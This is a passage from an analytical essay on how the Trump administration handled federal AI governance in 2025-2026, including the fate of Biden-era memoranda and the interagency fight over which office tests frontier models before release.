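The law explains much of what looks like agency routine here. OMB noted that the AI in Government Act of 2020 required it to issue the memorandum, and a separate statute requires the inventories. Trump's officials probably also kept these rules because they agreed with them. His own 2020 order had set out principles for trustworthy federal AI, so they were partly continuing his earlier policy.

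The chief AI officers are a better test, because the title came from Biden's order and Trump could have abolished it. His officials kept the post but changed its purpose. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the officers as "change agents and AI advocates." Desouza found a similar shift in the council where they meet, from managing risk towards speeding up adoption. In that study, 89 percent of the council's members under Trump had come from government jobs, compared with 19 percent under Biden. But the gap is hard to interpret, because the data included only nine members of the Trump council and the study classified the two groups by different career stages. A president who wants every agency to use AI has a clear reason to keep an official responsible for it, so we don't need bargaining to explain why the post survived.

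NIST published its risk framework, a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI, in January 2023, nine months before Order 14110, so revoking the order did not affect it. The Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change from the framework. That fits a division of labour in which the president's priorities determined a few politically charged edits and the agency kept its technical work.

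### The slow replacement of the 2024 memorandum

The survival of Biden's national security memorandum on AI is the most puzzling. In Order 14148, Trump gave his national security adviser 45 days, until early March 2025, to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. The AI memorandum remained in force for more than a year after that deadline. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25." Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) identifies Memorandum-25 as Biden's October 2024 memorandum.

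Trump's preferences alone don't explain the delay, because he could have rescinded the memorandum in 2025. It may have been a low priority, or defence and intelligence officials may have wanted to keep it until they had a replacement, since it encouraged them to use AI. The second explanation would be an example of bargaining, but no public evidence supports it.

Observers disagree about what the new memorandum does. EPIC, a privacy group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum weakens protections. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, read it together with an executive order from the same week as a turn towards caution. The text partly supports both readings. Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models without delay, but to ensure that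 their systems are reliable and controllable and that no company can disable them.

He also asked for rules on national security AI that are as consistent as appropriate with OMB's 2025 memorandum. Parts of a framework that OMB wrote under Biden could therefore come to cover systems that OMB's rules had always exempted.

OSTP's formal position had risen by the time of the new memorandum. OSTP had no formal role in overseeing the 2024 memorandum, but under the 2026 one the president's science adviser helps write the rules on AI governance, jointly leads planning for computing power and reviews the methods for testing national security AI before they are published. The 2026 memorandum is addressed to fifteen officials, but not to the Secretary of Commerce.

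## Which part of the government gets to test frontier models?

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It put the institute inside NIST, which the order required to develop testing guidelines. NIST is not a regulator, which probably made companies more willing to let it examine unreleased models.

The order gave the centre no money or new powers, so it started small and could test a model only if the developer agreed. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

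### Why the centre survived 2025

The centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had worked in Biden's White House. She left the centre in February 2025, and that June Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The centre dropped "safety" from its name, but its work changed less. Lutnick's announcement kept its voluntary agreements with developers, its guidance and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. He also gave it the jobs of assessing foreign rivals' models, including for hidden back doors, and opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. This is close to what Drezner's trade-off would predict, since the office survived by giving up its founding idea.

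There seems to be no public account of why Lutnick kept the centre. One possible reason is industry support. In October 2024 more than 60 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had asked Congress to make the centre permanent. Another is its usefulness for national security, and its new work on foreign models fits that explanation. But neither reason explains why the testing stayed in Commerce when another department could have done it. Lutnick may simply have wanted to keep a unit that gave his department a claim to a growing policy area. That explanation was hard to test in 2025 because nobody was openly trying to take the unit away.

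### Two directors in one month

In spring 2026 other officials tried to take over the testing. Anthropic's Mythos model had found more than 10,000 previously unknown software flaws across every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. A model that can find such flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, so national security officials now had a strong reason to want to see new models first.

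The White House was already divided over how to treat Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk because it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Yet on April 17, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, would meet the company's chief executive to discuss Mythos.

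That month Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run the testing centre. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said Commerce itself changed its mind while Burns was still being onboarded. But the Washington Post reported that Burns lost the job after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

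If the Post is right, the White House overruled a department on the choice of a fairly junior official. This fits Krasner's view that presidents control who takes part in policymaking, although there is no evidence that Trump himself was involved in the decision.

### The "knife fight"

On May 5 the centre announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. By that Friday the announcement had disappeared from NIST's website. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) cites the Washington Post's explanation that the White House was sensitive about it. The Next Web reported that managers told staff to take the page down without telling them why.

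Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had meanwhile proposed a new evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies. Commerce officials replied that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if those agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see the testing as a weapon. They thought a civilian tester could keep companies' trust and still give the government an early look at new models.

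The Next Web describes three camps: Commerce, national security officials, and aides who thought any regulation would slow American companies. The Post's unnamed sources called the conflict between Commerce and the security aides a "knife fight." The Next Web uses the same phrase, so the two accounts may not be independent.

Uren thought the intelligence agencies should help with testing but not be in charge of it. They know a great deal about cyberattacks, but a model might also help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and the NSA has no special expertise in that.

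Officials' positions matched their posts fairly well here. Lutnick's department defended its own unit against security officials working for the same president. That is the best evidence that Commerce's interest in the centre was real, and it makes the same motive more plausible for 2025. Cairncross fits the pattern less well. Under a simple version of Allison's maxim, he would have asked for the testing role himself, but he proposed giving it to someone else. His office coordinates policy and has no laboratories, so perhaps he preferred a tester he could influence to one that answered to Lutnick, though it is always possible to find an explanation like this afterwards.

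### The signing that Trump cancelled

By the middle of May the White House had a draft executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It shared the draft with companies on the evening of May 19, and OpenAI reportedly supported it (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On May 20 it invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing the next day. It cancelled the signing about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington.

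*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) attributes the cancellation to David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto adviser earlier in the year and joined an outside advisory council. An unnamed official said Sacks called the president "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed" the order. He reportedly argued that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system and help China catch up.

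The details are uncertain. Frazier and Rozenshtein put the call on Thursday morning, but Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites Politico for a conversation the night before. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, says Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied overnight. Politico also reported a logistical explanation, that the top chief executives couldn't come and would have sent deputies. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China.

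Others, reportedly including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, wanted Trump to sign. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had just urged him to make testing mandatory.

### What changed in twelve days

Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2, 2026. Gizmodo had published the full May draft, so readers can compare the two texts, which is rare for an executive order. Both use "covered frontier model" to mean a model whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold. Both also mention the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that protects civilian networks.

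| Question | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which models are covered? | The NSA's director, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA and others | Same |
| Who designs the tests? | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, through a classified process | Same |
| What does Commerce do? | NIST's director gives advice | The Commerce Secretary gives advice, through NIST's director |
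| How long does the government get? | Up to 90 days before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days |
| Can companies refuse? | Yes, and the text rules out using the section to create a licence | Same |

Neither text names the testing centre. The Next Web reported that the draft would have given the centre a formal mandate, but the published draft contains no such mandate. Both versions offer early access to "the Federal Government" without specifying which agency would receive the model. The drafters may have left this open for ordinary flexibility or to avoid settling the dispute.

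The signed order is closest to what the security officials wanted. The NSA sets the threshold through a classified process. Industry kept the programme voluntary and got a shorter window, though some companies had asked for 14 days. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, said in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, that Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway." Cairncross got a right to be consulted but did not get a centre under the Director of National Intelligence.

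Treasury's role is harder to explain without bargaining. The order puts Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Under normal agency routine, that job would have gone to CISA or NIST, and Trump is not known to have asked for Treasury. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that Treasury may have been chosen because Bessent played a large part in the response to Mythos. Banks were also among the obvious targets, which is a practical reason to choose Treasury, but many other industries run vulnerable software too.

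The new mention of the Commerce Secretary looks like a small victory for Lutnick, since other agencies could no longer consult his subordinate without him. It may also be an edit for consistency, because the same sentence already provided for consulting the NSA and CISA through the heads of their departments, and NIST was the exception.

This episode is the best evidence in the record for the bureaucratic politics model, because the order's text changed while the president stayed the same. In the worked example of clearance, a player's place in the procedure determined the outcome. Here access to Trump mattered more than any formal right to comment, since Sacks delayed the order for twelve days without having a place in the procedure.

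Krasner could reply that this shows a president in full control, since Trump decided whom to listen to and could have ignored the call. Sacks also seems to have changed Trump's mind by argument, which Bendor and Hammond would call persuasion because Sacks had nothing to trade. But a fixed presidential preference can't easily explain why Trump planned to sign the order, refused, and then signed nearly the same one. He seems to have disliked regulation in general and to have had no settled view on the clauses, so whoever reached him had a lot of influence over them.

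### Commerce finds another lever

The order weakened the centre almost at once. In June the administration told it to stop publishing its evaluations of leading models, according to Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) counts more than 40 evaluations published before the halt and names Cairncross as one of the officials responsible. The Standing is an unsigned news tracker, so his role is doubtful. The halt is better supported, because the Associated Press was still reporting it in November.

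That same month, however, Lutnick used a power that did not depend on the order. He imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to take down its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* judged that he had in effect created a licensing regime, days after Trump signed the order, which has a clause against mandatory licensing. The controls don't strictly conflict with that clause, because it limits only what its section of the order authorises and doesn't affect Commerce's existing powers. Lutnick lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks and said the company had dealt with the government's concerns, according to NDTV's *US AI Safety Agency Head Chris Fall Resigns After Three Months*.

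Lutnick's legal authority gave him a clear bargaining advantage. Unnamed sources told Axios that he had been out of favour until the dispute with Anthropic restored his standing. He was soon leading talks on access to advanced models at the G7 summit and standing beside Trump at the press conference. The centre gained little from Lutnick's rise. Although Fall held technical meetings in Washington, Cairncross did too.

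Axios also reported a worsening clash between Cairncross and Bessent, citing unnamed sources. They said Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent's side thought Cairncross lacked urgency. The White House denied it. Spokeswoman Liz Huston said the president's team, "including Secretary Bessent and Sean Cairncross, is working closely together."

The timing alone can't separate two possible causes of the change in policy, the change in advisers and the arrival of Mythos. Sacks had left, his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave, and within months an administration that had avoided regulating AI was restricting one company's models. But Mythos arrived in the same period, and a president with unchanged advisers might have reacted to it in much the same way.

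Fall resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, would also act as head of the centre. On August 3, the first working day after the order's 60-day deadline, the White House announced that the voluntary testing framework was final. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that the White House did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date. Outsiders therefore can't tell what role, if any, the centre has in the framework.

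### The second renaming

On September 29 Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence," according to a White House fact sheet headed "The Era of Super Intelligence." The same day the White House presented a voluntary accord with AI companies. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing," and the Associated Press found that his administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

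By October 12 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name uses the president's preferred term, so it probably follows from the September order. Bargaining does not help explain the change, because Trump wanted the new term and the agency adopted it.

In early October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Vance and Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Cairncross had failed in May to get a testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence, but by October the director was coordinating AI policy for the whole government.

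### Moving the staff without moving the centre

The rivalry between Commerce and OSTP became public that month. The administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to Kratsios at OSTP and to Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. An unnamed White House official blamed problems coordinating with Commerce. An unnamed senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. Each official's account flattered their own side, as Allison would expect, and neither is easy to check.

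In November two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House arrangement was informal. They said staff had been asked to report to a White House office while the centre stayed in Commerce. Critics feared that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others thought the centre might gain influence and money by being closer to the president. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre and instead pointed to the new Force and to a report on risks that Trump had commissioned.

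Such an arrangement is easier because the centre has had little legal protection. In 2024, House and Senate committees approved bills to establish it by statute, but neither became law. Its two renamings and informal change of supervisors suggest that no later statute has fixed its name or its place in government. Members of Congress did start asking in August why the evaluations had stopped. If a statute had established the centre, its director could at least have cited a legal duty when other officials wanted the work moved or kept quiet.

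Wiles had been managing these rivalries. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* calls her the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the previous eight months, who coordinated the departments and agencies involved. In June, Axios had described a smaller role, saying she was not usually involved in daily AI policy but had listened to Bessent's worries about the banks and helped reopen contact with Anthropic. Trump moved her to another role on November 6 (Phillips, 2026, *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role*) and named Stephen Miller to succeed her (White House, 2026, *President Trump Names Stephen Miller as 33rd White House Chief of Staff*).

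Cairncross left his post within two weeks. Two unnamed White House officials said that Miller had pushed him out for lacking cyber credentials, while two other unnamed sources called the departure amicable (Hanson, 2026, *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos*). Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, took over as acting director, according to Matishak (2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*).

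These changes offer a better test than January 2025 did, because two of the main players have changed under the same president. If Davies also tries to move testing towards the intelligence agencies, the post probably matters more than the person. As of early December, she has been in the job for about two weeks, and the centre still has no permanent director.
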